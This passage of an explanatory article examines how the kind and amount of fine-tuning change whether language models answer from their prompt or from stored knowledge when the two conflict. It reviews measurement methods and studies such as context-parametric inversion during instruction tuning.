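# How the amount and kind of fine-tuning change whether a language model follows its prompt or its training

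## What does it mean for a model to go by its training or by its prompt?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The facts it uses can come from its training or its prompt. Training stores facts in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and the model can recall many of these facts when asked a question without any supporting text. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. The model can also use facts from its context, the text in the prompt, such as an instruction, a pasted web page, or a passage fetched by a search tool. Usually the two sources agree, or only one contains the answer.

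A model's training and its prompt sometimes conflict. Suppose a company that sells coffee machines trained a model further last year on its handbook, which gave customers 30 days to return a machine. This spring the company cut the period to 14 days. Retraining the model would cost money, so the company put the new rule in the prompt instead. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) raises the same difficulty about correcting stored knowledge in general. When a customer asks how long she has to return her machine, the stored answer is "30 days" and the context answer is "14 days".

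This is a knowledge conflict, meaning that the context and the model's parametric knowledge support different answers. A model's context reliance is the share of such conflicts in which it gives the answer from the context. The coffee-machine company wants that share to be high for questions about its return rule. Whether it is high depends partly on the kind and amount of training the model has had.

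### The kinds of training

Pretraining comes first and is by far the longest stage. An algorithm called an optimiser adjusts the weights, over billions or trillions of examples, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The resulting model is commonly called a base model, the term used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A base model continues text, so if it is given a question about returns, it may answer or it may write three more customer questions.

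Instruction tuning trains the base model on pairs of requests and good responses. The model still learns to predict tokens, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes an objective that includes only the response tokens, given the request. Many requests include a passage to answer from, so this stage can also change how the model treats passages in general.

Preference training uses comparisons between better and worse responses, which suits qualities such as tone or safety that have no single correct answer. In the older procedure, developers train a separate reward model on the comparisons, then optimise the language model against its scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats as the main one-stage alternative, does not use a separate reward model.

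The coffee-machine company fine-tuned its model on domain documents, which put "30 days" into the weights. Fine-tuning of this kind resembles a short extra period of pretraining on a narrow collection of text. In a variant called synthetic document fine-tuning, a developer generates many documents that all treat a chosen claim as true.

LoRA is a way of changing a model's weights that developers can use with any of these kinds of fine-tuning. The original weight matrix W₀ stays fixed, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to W₀. Together, A and B are called an adapter. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the resulting matrix as W = W₀ + AB. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B with an inner dimension of 16 contain about 131,000 in total, less than one per cent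 as many. A fact learned through an adapter counts here as parametric knowledge, since the model can recall it even when the prompt doesn't contain it.

### What "more fine-tuning" can mean

Suppose the company's handbook runs to 200 documents, ten of which mention the return period, and training processes 20 documents at a time. Each batch of 20 produces one update of the weights, called a step, and ten steps make one pass through the handbook, called an epoch. The learning rate sets how large each step is. The company can also vary how many documents state a given fact, and whether training changes all the weights or only an adapter. Fine-tuning intensity refers to all of these quantities, not to a single setting.

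The same number of training steps can involve different amounts of repetition. Thirty steps could mean three epochs of the coffee-machine company's handbook, or one epoch of a handbook three times as long in which thirty documents mention the return period. Either way training covers the rule thirty times, but with ten wordings in the first case and thirty in the second. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested the difference with invented facts, such as a metal that melts when cooled. They trained Qwen3 models either on one statement repeated in two formats or on 24 varied examples of the same fact. After repetition, models could often state the fact but not use it. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher when graders accepted a bare restatement than when they required the right conclusion. After varied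 examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Extending the repetition to 192 steps did not consistently improve accuracy on questions that required using the fact. A model trained on repeated wordings of the company's return rule might likewise recite "30 days" but fail to tell a customer whether a machine bought on 1 March can be returned on 20 March.

The number of epochs alone also doesn't show when training has gone too far. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that models could go through the same fine-tuning data up to 64 times before they began to overfit, meaning that they got better on the training examples but worse on new ones.

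Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves one effect of fine-tuning unchanged but alters another. They pretrained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that lacked some of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, after a number of steps proportional to 1/rate. But they could still interpret those rules in context for orders of magnitude longer, and lost that ability only after a number of steps proportional to 1/rate².

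The square arises because random noise in the updates partly cancels. The distance it carries the weights grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so half the learning rate needs four times as many steps. A consistent push adds up in proportion to the number of steps, so half the rate needs only twice as many. A developer who halves the rate and doubles the steps therefore gets the same quick change in behaviour but stays further from the slow loss underneath. If the original run was just long enough to reach that loss, the new one covers only half the steps required. The measurements come from a toy setting, though the paper also reports a similar separation in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

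Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 to use software tools, for two epochs in each run. The run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a set of older abilities. Models that learn the new material equally well can still forget different amounts. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), very small models trained on English text were fine-tuned on Spanish until all had reached the same error on Spanish, and those fine-tuned at a higher learning rate had forgotten more English.

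LoRA, which trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, has a reputation for forgetting less, and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA models stay closer to their pretrained knowledge. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) reproduced the effect only when they compared each method at its best learning rate for the new task. When they varied the rate, they could match every LoRA model with a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. The same learning rate also has different effects in the two methods. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) cites an estimate that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and reports a task on which full fine-tuning behaved like LoRA at about eight times the rate. O'Neill and colleagues,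 trying to match the two methods for accuracy, ended up with a LoRA rate nearly seven times the rate for full fine-tuning. The use of LoRA is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning changed a model only slightly.

### Strengthening a fact and changing a habit

Fine-tuning can lower context reliance in two ways. It can strengthen one stored fact, so that the prompt is less likely to override "30 days". It can also change how the model weighs its prompt against its training in general, so that it gives less weight to passages on any subject.

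A little arithmetic separates the two. Before it produces an answer, a model has a score for each candidate. Call the score of the context answer z_c and that of the stored answer z_a. The model converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so if only these two answers are in play,

P(context answer) = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_c) + e^(z_a)) = sigmoid(z_c − z_a),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Only the gap between the scores matters. Researchers measure the same gap in real models: Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, compare the log-probabilities of the two answers, and Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, subtract one raw score from the other.

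In an illustration with made-up numbers, the context answer, "14 days", scores 3 and the stored answer, "30 days", scores 2. The model then gives the context answer 73% of the time. If further training on the old handbook raises the stored answer's score to 5, that figure drops to 12%. If fine-tuning instead leaves the stored answer's score at 2 but halves the weight of everything in the context, "14 days" scores 1.5 and the figure is 38%. The table adds another rule that the company has changed, on the length of the warranty, for which the old answer is less firmly stored.

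| Chance of the context answer (illustrative) | Return period | Warranty |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 73% | 88% |
| Stored return period strengthened | 12% | 88% |
| All context scores halved | 38% | 62% |

An observer who asked only about the return period would struggle to tell the two changes apart. If the software always picks the likelier answer, as it often does, either change switches the reply from "14 days" to "30 days". Asking about the warranty distinguishes them, because only a change of habit affects the answer about a fact that the extra training did not cover.

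There is evidence for each half of this picture. On fact strength, Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, had five models answer a question and then showed them a sentence that contradicted the answer. The odds of switching to the new answer fell by 31 to 40% for each unit increase in the logarithm of the subject's Wikipedia page views, a drop of about 0.4 to 0.5 in z_c − z_a. When the models saw the sentence before answering, four of the five followed it almost regardless of how famous the subject was. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, tested a base model's answer against one false answer in an adapter and another in the prompt. The base model had initially given its own answer an average probability of 0.96 in the cases where that answer persisted, and 0.84 in the cases where the prompt's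 answer replaced it.

The best evidence for the habit is that training on some facts changes how a model handles others. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, found that instruction tuning on general requests reversed whether two base models went by the prompt or by their training on facts they had already learned. Pandere and colleagues compared three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found that largely the same attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) determined the outcome of conflicts before and after tuning, but with different strengths. The two papers disagree about whether instruction tuning moves models toward the prompt or toward their training, but both found a change that affected many facts at once. A similar effect appears when models retrieve learned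 facts and there is no conflict with the prompt. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models trained on certain facts only as plain statements could produce none of them in list form. When training put 20% of a larger set of facts into request form, but never the tested facts, models could produce 74% of the tested facts in list form.

Forgetting seems to divide in the same way. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a model the biographies of invented people and then fine-tuned it on new ones. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed and then partly came back, although those facts never reappeared in training. The collapse came from a shift that added the same bias to the scores for every fact in the group. Individual facts then eroded more slowly. The experiment did not give the model a passage that competed with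 its memory, so it offers a parallel rather than direct evidence about context reliance. But it suggests that a model can fail to give a stored answer for reasons that have little to do with how well the answer is stored.

The formula leaves out cases where the model gives neither answer, which made up about 7% of Zheng and colleagues' cases. It also doesn't account for the prompt's wording, which affects the scores, so a "general habit" holds across different facts but much less across different ways of asking. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed only the phrasing of the question, the rate of memorised answers in one model moved by as much as 95 percentage points.

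### Why neither source should always win

High context reliance is good in some cases, such as the new return rule, but not in all. Fouilhé and colleagues give a similar example from public knowledge. A model that learned that Argentina are football's world champions was right from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, and a sentence in the prompt can supply the correction.

But the coffee-machine company's search tool might also fetch a draft with a typing error, "140 days", or a customer might paste in a false statement that the return period is now a year. The real update, the error and the false statement would all appear as text in the prompt and contradict what the model learned in training. A model that always followed its prompt would give the customer a year to return the machine, while one that always followed its training would reject the real update along with the false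 statement.

The same model can rely too heavily on its prompt in one task and too heavily on its training in another. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) asked models to answer from their own knowledge while the prompt contained a distracting passage. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with its stored answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted that answer implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. When told to answer only from the passage, the model was about 31 points less accurate with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that matched its stored answer.

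## How do researchers measure which source wins?

Nearly all the evidence on context reliance comes from variations on one experiment. A researcher picks a fact the model learned in training, such as the capital of Poland, and writes a passage that contradicts it, called a counterfactual context. In the simplest version, from Fouilhé and colleagues, the whole passage is "The capital of Poland is London." The researcher then asks for the capital of Poland. "London" counts as a context answer, "Warsaw" as a memory answer, and anything else, including a refusal, as neither. Small choices at each step can change the resulting percentages a lot.

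### Checking that the model knows the fact

If a model never learned that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, the answer "London" can't show how it handles a conflict between its prompt and its training. Fouilhé and colleagues found this problem in small models. When asked who wrote a given book, with no passage in the prompt, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters got none right. They also almost never answered from memory when a passage named a false author, but this reflects a lack of knowledge rather than a preference for the prompt.

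Researchers therefore screen their questions, with varying strictness. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) kept the questions that a model answered correctly when given the original passage. A model can pass that test by reading the passage, even if it remembers nothing about the subject. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked eight models each question with no passage and had them write background text to support their answers. They then showed each model its own text and asked again. On PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and creative works, between 2% and 17% of the answers changed. Xie and colleagues dropped those questions because, they reasoned, the model had no firm belief to contradict.

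Strict screening leaves each model with a different set of questions. Sun and colleagues asked models to accept or reject each of two rival answers in several wordings. They kept a question for a model only if that model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. This left 7,250 questions for GPT-5.2 and 177 for the much smaller OLMo2-7B, so a difference between their averages may come from the questions.

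A model's stored answer can conflict with a passage even when the stored answer is wrong. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) kept only questions a model got wrong, then gave it a real document containing the right answer. In one case the model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and the correct answer, given in the document, was cholera. This setup is closer to what the coffee-machine company wants from its prompt, but wrong answers may be easier to override than right ones. In one of the conditions Jeripity Venkata tested, Llama 4 Maverick gave the context answer on 83% of the questions it had first got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

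### Writing the contradicting passage

Longpre and colleagues took real passages and replaced every mention of the answer with another name of the same broad type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in April 1917. Software can make these replacements for thousands of questions. Human graders found 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. But a name of the same broad type can still fit the passage badly. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) cites a swap that made "Heartbreak Hotel" the team the Lions played on Thanksgiving.

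Even when researchers replace the answer in a passage with a sensible alternative, the rest of the passage still contains clues to the old answer. Xie and colleagues give the example of a sentence that names London as the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. A model that answers "Washington" may be using the passage rather than ignoring it.

Researchers can instead have a language model write a false passage from scratch. Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write a passage claiming that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France. The passage also mentioned a royal palace and a government website. Text written this way contains fewer clues to the old answer than a swapped passage does. It also repeats its claim and cites an authority, so the two kinds of passage differ in more than coherence.

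Repetition alone has a large effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false capital twice instead of once, context answers rose to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model. Padding also matters, but unpredictably. Placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised context answers from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model and lowered them by up to 39 percentage points in other families. A fluent passage of about the same length that supported the false claim raised context answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points, which is good evidence that the effect of a coherent passage isn't due to its length alone.

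Models resist real documents less than tests with either kind of invented passage suggest. In Kortukov and colleagues' experiments, three models kept their old wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. About a fifth of the answers changed but were still wrong, which looks more like misreading the document than relying on memory. Models were more likely to keep the old answer if it also appeared somewhere in the document. Swapping every mention of a name avoids this problem. Augenstein also reports, from a comparison with evidence gathered for real fact-checks, that synthetic passages exaggerate how often models reject the text they are given.

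### Asking the question and scoring the answer

The wording of the question can reverse a result. Fouilhé and colleagues found the 95-point swing mentioned earlier in Qwen3-14B. The model never answered from memory when they used a plain question-and-answer format, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the same phrase for another country.

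For scoring, many papers use the memorisation ratio that Longpre and colleagues introduced:

memorisation ratio = memory answers / (memory answers + context answers).

The memorisation ratio leaves out every reply that gave neither answer. Suppose that in 100 conflicts one model gives 75 context answers and 25 memory answers, while another gives 45 context answers, 15 memory answers and 40 replies that are neither. Both have a memorisation ratio of 25%, but context reliance is 75% for the first model and 45% for the second.

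The "neither" category also includes scoring errors. Longpre and colleagues required an exact match, then read a sample of 40 "neither" replies to swapped passages. A fifth gave one of the two answers in another form, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros". Almost half (47.5%) gave an invented answer that was not in the passage.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the matching problem. Xie and colleagues, for example, had their models choose between the memory answer, the context answer and "uncertain". But the options show the model an answer it might not have produced unprompted. Fouilhé and colleagues checked the method described earlier, comparing the probabilities of the two answers, against written replies. The two methods agreed closely on the rate of memory answers (a correlation of 0.98) and less well on context answers (0.73), mainly because comparing probabilities cannot detect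 a third answer.

Many recent studies use a second language model as a judge. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), a Llama 3 model sorts replies by meaning into memory, context and neither. But what the judge learned in training can interfere with its grading. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues had 13 models grade answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. On a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random name or term of the same type, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell by only about two points. Accuracy fell most when the answer matched the false reference. Context answers in counterfactual experiments are of this kind, because they repeat a false claim from the prompt. A weak judge could therefore make models seem to rely on memory more than they do.

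### Stubborn models and receptive models

The best-known disagreement is between Longpre and colleagues, who found that models often answered from memory despite a contradicting passage, and Xie and colleagues, who found that models readily followed the passage. Jeripity Venkata summarises the two results as about 47% of answers kept from memory and about 96% following the passage. Those numbers are now mostly of historical interest, and the 47% should be treated with caution. Longpre and colleagues themselves report that models returned to the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on the Natural Questions question set, and up to 75% after training on NewsQA. The 96% corresponds to ChatGPT's memorisation ratio of 3.7% on PopQA when both of the passages it was given contradicted its memory. Across Xie and colleagues' eight models, that ratio ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%, and it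 reached 44.9% for one small model on true-or-false questions that need several steps of reasoning.

The kind of passage explains part of the gap. When Xie and colleagues gave the same models passages with swapped names, the models tended to keep their stored answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. But the two papers also differ in how the models were trained. Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on the question sets, whereas Xie and colleagues only prompted finished chat models. One of the fine-tuned models had a memorisation ratio of 29.5% on questions from its fine-tuning data, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. Much of the tendency to keep stored answers seems to have come from the fine-tuning.

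The models Xie and colleagues tested were much less likely to follow a contradicting passage when the prompt also contained one supporting the stored answer. With one passage for each answer, GPT-4's memorisation ratio was 65% overall and about 80% for the most popular subjects. The ratio also depended on the order of the passages. Llama2-7B's was 33% when the passage supporting the stored answer came first and 83% when it came last.

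### Committing to an answer, or being told which source to use

In May 2026 Jeripity Venkata proposed that researchers had been comparing three different situations, or regimes. In the first, the model sees only a contradicting passage. In the second, the model has already given its own answer when it sees the passage. In the third, the instructions specify which source the model should follow. The study tested all three regimes with 450 PopQA questions, five models and 9,970 model calls.

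To make a model commit to its earlier answer, Jeripity Venkata placed that answer in the conversation as the model's previous turn, then presented the contradicting sentence and repeated the question. The instruction tests used 100 questions with an instruction either to use only the document or to answer from the model's own knowledge.

| Context answers, Jeripity Venkata | Sentence alone | After committing | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
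|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The instructions had by far the largest effect, enough to reverse the result for three of the models. Commitment had a moderate effect, which was larger for well-known facts. Claude switched on 95% of questions about the most obscure subjects and 72% of those about the most famous. GPT-5.5's switching rate stayed at 98% when its answer was only quoted back to it after "You said", in a single message.

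The study has one author and several limitations. It always presented the evidence as a short, assertive sentence, so the claim that passage quality decides the outcome when a passage stands alone rests on earlier papers. It did not screen for facts the models knew, and they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a passage. The message sent after a model committed to an answer also warned that a new source disagreed. The lone sentence carried no such warning, so the warning may explain some of the drop. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies after commitment gave neither answer, so its low figure partly reflects hedging. The discussion also gives GPT-5.5's rate on well-known facts as 94.6%, but the paper's results show that this is the rate for obscure facts. The correct figure is 71.0%.

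Other studies partly support the finding about famous facts. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of 31 models answered from memory more often when asked about frequently mentioned countries. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such pattern, possibly because models trained on enough text store even rare facts firmly. Augenstein reports that popularity predicts resistance less well than whether a fact changes over time or is open to dispute. Such facts are harder to override with a passage than facts that never change, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use prompts for updates. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect in PopQA, using how often editors revised the subject's entry in the database Wikidata, and found none. But PopQA consists mostly of stable facts, such as who directed a film, so it is poorly suited to detecting the effect.

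### The same conflict in different tasks

Sun and colleagues mainly varied the task. They used the same conflicts in five tasks: copying the relevant sentence from the passage, answering from the passage alone, answering from memory with the passage as a distraction, reporting both the passage's answer and the model's own, and reconciling two passages that disagree.

Conflict between the passage and the model's memory hardly affected copying, and Mistral-7B even scored somewhat higher on implausible false passages than on passages that matched its memory. When it had to answer from the passage, its accuracy fell from 65% with a passage that agreed with its memory to 29% with a plausible one that contradicted it. When it had to answer from memory, a plausible false passage cut its accuracy from 63% to 18%. As with GPT-5.2, running only one of these two question-answering tasks would give a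 one-sided picture. Making the instructions firmer or gentler changed the scores but not the pattern.

This differs from the 100% rates in the table above, where every model followed an instruction to use only the document. The difference is probably due to how hard the reading was. Jeripity Venkata's sentence stated the answer outright, while Sun and colleagues' passages often required some inference, which makes stored knowledge more likely to interfere. Sun and colleagues' accuracy scores also reflect reading skill, not just the choice of source, since Mistral missed a third of the questions even when the passage and its stored knowledge agreed.

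### What a fine-tuning study has to hold fixed

To measure the effect of fine-tuning, researchers run one of these tests before and after training and attribute the difference to the training. This is justified only if the questions, passages, wording and scoring stay the same and the researchers track what the model knows at both points.

Knowledge is the hardest of these to control, because fine-tuning changes it. Suppose a model knows 800 of 1,000 test facts before fine-tuning and gives the memory answer on 400 of them when the prompt conflicts. Afterwards it knows 600 and gives the memory answer on 300. Among the facts it knows, the rate is 50% both times, so its tendency to follow the prompt hasn't changed. Over all 1,000 questions, however, the rate falls from 40% to 30%, because the model has forgotten some of the facts. The cleanest comparison uses facts that the model knows both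 before and after fine-tuning, and reports separately on any that the fine-tuning taught or strengthened, such as the coffee-machine company's 30 days.

The passages should also be identical before and after training. Xie and colleagues write each passage to contradict the model's current answer, so a method like theirs would produce new passages after training whenever the answer had changed.

Fouilhé and colleagues gave all 31 models the same raw text, without the special formatting chat models normally receive, because formatting only the tuned models would have mixed the effects of training and formatting. They also cut every reply off after ten tokens. These choices keep the comparison even, but raw text tests chat models in a form few users ever see, and the cutoff leaves no room for models trained to reason at length to do so. Testing both formats before and after training would separate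 the two effects but require twice as many runs.

Fine-tuning can also change skills that the test depends on. A tuned model may have become better at obeying instructions such as "use only the document", so the study should include prompts that name no preferred source. The model may also have become better or worse at reading. Researchers can check this with a passage about an invented person, whom the model cannot know from training. If the tuned model finds fewer answers in that passage too, then a drop in the answers it takes from the document about Warsaw is not evidence that it relies more on its memory.

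Researchers also need to use the same scorer before and after fine-tuning, and to count replies that follow neither source separately. Tuned models may hedge more or write longer replies. If hedging reduces the replies that follow each source by the same proportion, context reliance falls but the memorisation ratio doesn't change, so two studies of the same model could reach different conclusions.

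## What happens to reliance on the prompt as instruction tuning goes on?

Comparing a model only before and after instruction tuning can miss large changes in context reliance along the way. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested models every 50 steps during tuning. Context reliance rose early in the run and then fell, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. Their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is still the main evidence on how context reliance changes within a single training run.

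The experiments started from three base models, Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B, each with about 7 billion parameters. Each run lasted up to two epochs on one of three public instruction sets. TULU is a mixture of existing collections, UltraChat consists of long conversations, and Alpaca consists of short requests and responses. The appendix has charts for six of the nine possible pairings of model and dataset, with Mistral-7B only on UltraChat. Most runs used LoRA with a rank (inner dimension) of 128.

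### Three kinds of conflict

Goyal and colleagues wrote three test sets, which they kept the same throughout training. The table gives an item from each.

| Test set | What the prompt contains | Context answer | Memory answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered biographies | The life of Leonardo da Vinci under the name Enrico Fermi, then a question about who made the Mona Lisa | Enrico Fermi | Leonardo da Vinci |
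| Invented world events | A report that an earthquake in 2030 destroyed Kabul and the government moved to Herat, then a question about Afghanistan's capital | Herat | Kabul |
| Changed quotations | A request for a quotation ending in "heavy", followed by "Absence makes the heart grow" | heavy | fonder |

The Kabul item is the closest to the coffee-machine company's problem, because the stored answer used to be right and the passage describes what changed. But other items in the same set are false, such as a passage in which Iraq invades Qatar in 1990 instead of Kuwait.

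The biographies have the weakness of swapped names described earlier. The Fermi passage still describes someone who was born in Vinci in 1452 and painted "The Last Supper" in Milan, so a model that answers "Leonardo" may have read it carefully. The quotations test whether a model will follow an instruction when a familiar phrase would lead it to answer differently. They involve no disputed fact, since nobody claims that the proverb really ends in "heavy". Because the sets differ in these ways, a pattern that appears in all three is unlikely to come from a quirk in how the researchers wrote one of them.

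### The rise and the fall

When Goyal and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on TULU, its context reliance rose from about 30% to about 60%, then fell to about 35%. On the invented world events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Context reliance generally rose and then fell with the other models and instruction sets too, but it peaked at different levels and at different points in training.

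Testing Llama2-7B only at the start and end of the first of these curves would have shown a gain of five points and missed both the peak and the 25-point loss after it. Goyal and colleagues originally wrote in the paper's subtitle that instruction tuning "may not actually improve" context reliance, and later changed this to "can worsen". The original wording fits the 30-60-35 curve better, because the model ended slightly above where it began, though "worsen" is right if the comparison is with the peak.

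Some of the early rise in context reliance may come from the model learning to answer questions at all, which a base model does in the first few hundred steps of instruction tuning. This would raise context reliance even if the model's preference between its prompt and its training stayed the same. The later fall is harder to explain this way, since by then the model has learned the format.

Benchmark scores did not reveal the fall. Goyal and colleagues tracked general progress by averaging scores on four benchmarks: GSM8K (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (reasoning) and SQuAD (questions about a passage). Even SQuAD can miss a model that has stopped relying on passages, because its passages agree with the facts and a model that answers from memory can still score well. A developer who keeps the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the best average would probably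 keep one from well after the peak.

### What did not cause the fall

Several ordinary explanations could account for a fall like this, and Goyal and colleagues tested them mainly by changing the training data for Llama2-7B.

Overfitting to repeated examples can't have started the fall in context reliance, because reliance peaked before the end of the first epoch, when the model had not yet seen any example twice. Repetition may have deepened the fall in the second epoch by leading the model to memorise examples and rely less on its prompt. The rising benchmark scores are evidence against a general decline in the model's abilities.

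Another possibility is that the instruction data strengthened the model's memory of the particular facts in the test. To check, Goyal and colleagues used a fourth test set, in which a passage of invented history gives a country the wrong capital, such as Lyon for France. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mentioned a country or its capital. After the researchers removed these examples, context reliance on the capitals test still rose and then fell, so training changed the model's answers about facts that the training data did not cover.

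The result rules out direct strengthening of those facts but doesn't show what general change took place. The model might have started giving less weight to passages, or it might have become better at retrieving all kinds of stored facts, including ones absent from the instruction data, as happened when training put unrelated facts into request form. Either change would lower z_c − z_a across many facts, so filtering out country names can't distinguish between them.

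Alpaca also contains many requests with no passage, so context reliance might fall because the model is trained too much on answering from memory. Goyal and colleagues trained on only the examples that included some input text, about 30% of the set. Context reliance still rose and then fell, so a shortage of examples with a passage is not enough to explain the fall, although pure recall examples may make it worse.

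The most surprising of these controls used SQuAD, where every answer appears word for word in the accompanying passage, so training on it directly rewards copying from the prompt. When the researchers fine-tuned on SQuAD's training set alone, context reliance on the capitals test again rose and then fell, even as accuracy on SQuAD's test questions improved. The fall therefore does not depend on the mixed content of general instruction sets. A model can get better at finding answers in passages that agree with what it has already learned, while becoming less likely to use an answer from a passage that disagrees.

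### Examples that do not need their passage

Goyal and colleagues traced the fall in reliance on the prompt to training examples that include a passage the model doesn't need. Suppose an example asks which country Lionel Messi plays for and includes an overview of his career. The model can already produce "Argentina" without the overview, so the example does little to teach it to use the passage. An example that asks for the top five players according to a table of scores does more to teach this, because the model can't answer from memory.

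They call an example context-critical if the model needs the passage for the whole answer, and non-context-critical if it could largely predict the answer without it. To measure this, they remove the passage and calculate the perplexity of the correct answer. For an answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, and a request q without its passage, perplexity is

exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(y_t | q, y₁ … y_{t−1}) ).

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses among at each token. If the model gives every token of the correct answer a probability of 90%, the perplexity is about 1.1. If it gives every token 5%, the perplexity is 20.

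The formula includes the earlier tokens of the correct answer because the model sees them during training (teacher forcing). These tokens can make the passage unnecessary for most of an answer. Another of the paper's examples asks for the top scorers from a country, and the passage contains only the country's name. Without the passage, the model can't guess the first player. But once the training text has supplied that player's name, the model can infer the country and predict the rest of the list. With made-up probabilities of 1% for the first of ten tokens and 80% for each of the others, the perplexity is only about 1.9. The example therefore counts as non-context-critical, even though its first token depends heavily on the passage.

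Goyal and colleagues then removed the 25% of Alpaca examples that had the lowest perplexity when their passage was left out. Llama2-7B's context reliance on the test of invented world events now rose and then barely dropped. When they applied the same filter to SQuAD, context reliance on the capitals test did not drop at all. Their explanation is that, partway through training, different examples start to have the most influence on the weights.

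Training on the filtered data also produced lower benchmark scores than training on all of Alpaca, so the model may have learned less and not yet reached the point where context reliance starts to fall. The passage-only run counts against this explanation, because it discarded far more data and also lowered benchmark scores, but context reliance still fell. Which examples are removed therefore seems to matter more than how many. The 25% cut-off is less well supported, since it is a fixed share rather than a natural boundary between two types of example, and the best cut-off could differ between datasets.

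It could also differ between models, because whether an example is context-critical depends on what the model knows. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, make the same point about their own measure, which uses attention instead of perplexity. For each token of a response, they add up the model's attention to the user's text, using the attention head that attends to that text most. They average this over the response and treat a score above 0.6 as a sign that the response depends on the context. By this measure, 10% of the requests in ShareGPT, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, were context-dependent, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM.

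Unlike the perplexity measure, the attention measure works on conversations where nobody has marked which part of the request is the passage. But the user's text includes the question, so a high score may only mean that the model attended closely to the question. With either measure, a developer would probably have to recalculate which examples are critical for each new base model, because more of the same passages will be redundant for a model that has already learned more.

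### Instructions, full fine-tuning and chat formatting

In the main tests, the prompt gave the passage as "background" and then asked the question, without saying which source to use. The tuned models may have taken the question as a request for the truth. To test this, Goyal and colleagues added an instruction to answer "based on the input context only" and repeated the measurements on Llama2-7B during training on TULU. Context reliance fell by a similar amount, and other wordings, including one that described the task as reading comprehension, gave similar results. Ambiguity about what the user wanted therefore explains little of the fall in this model.

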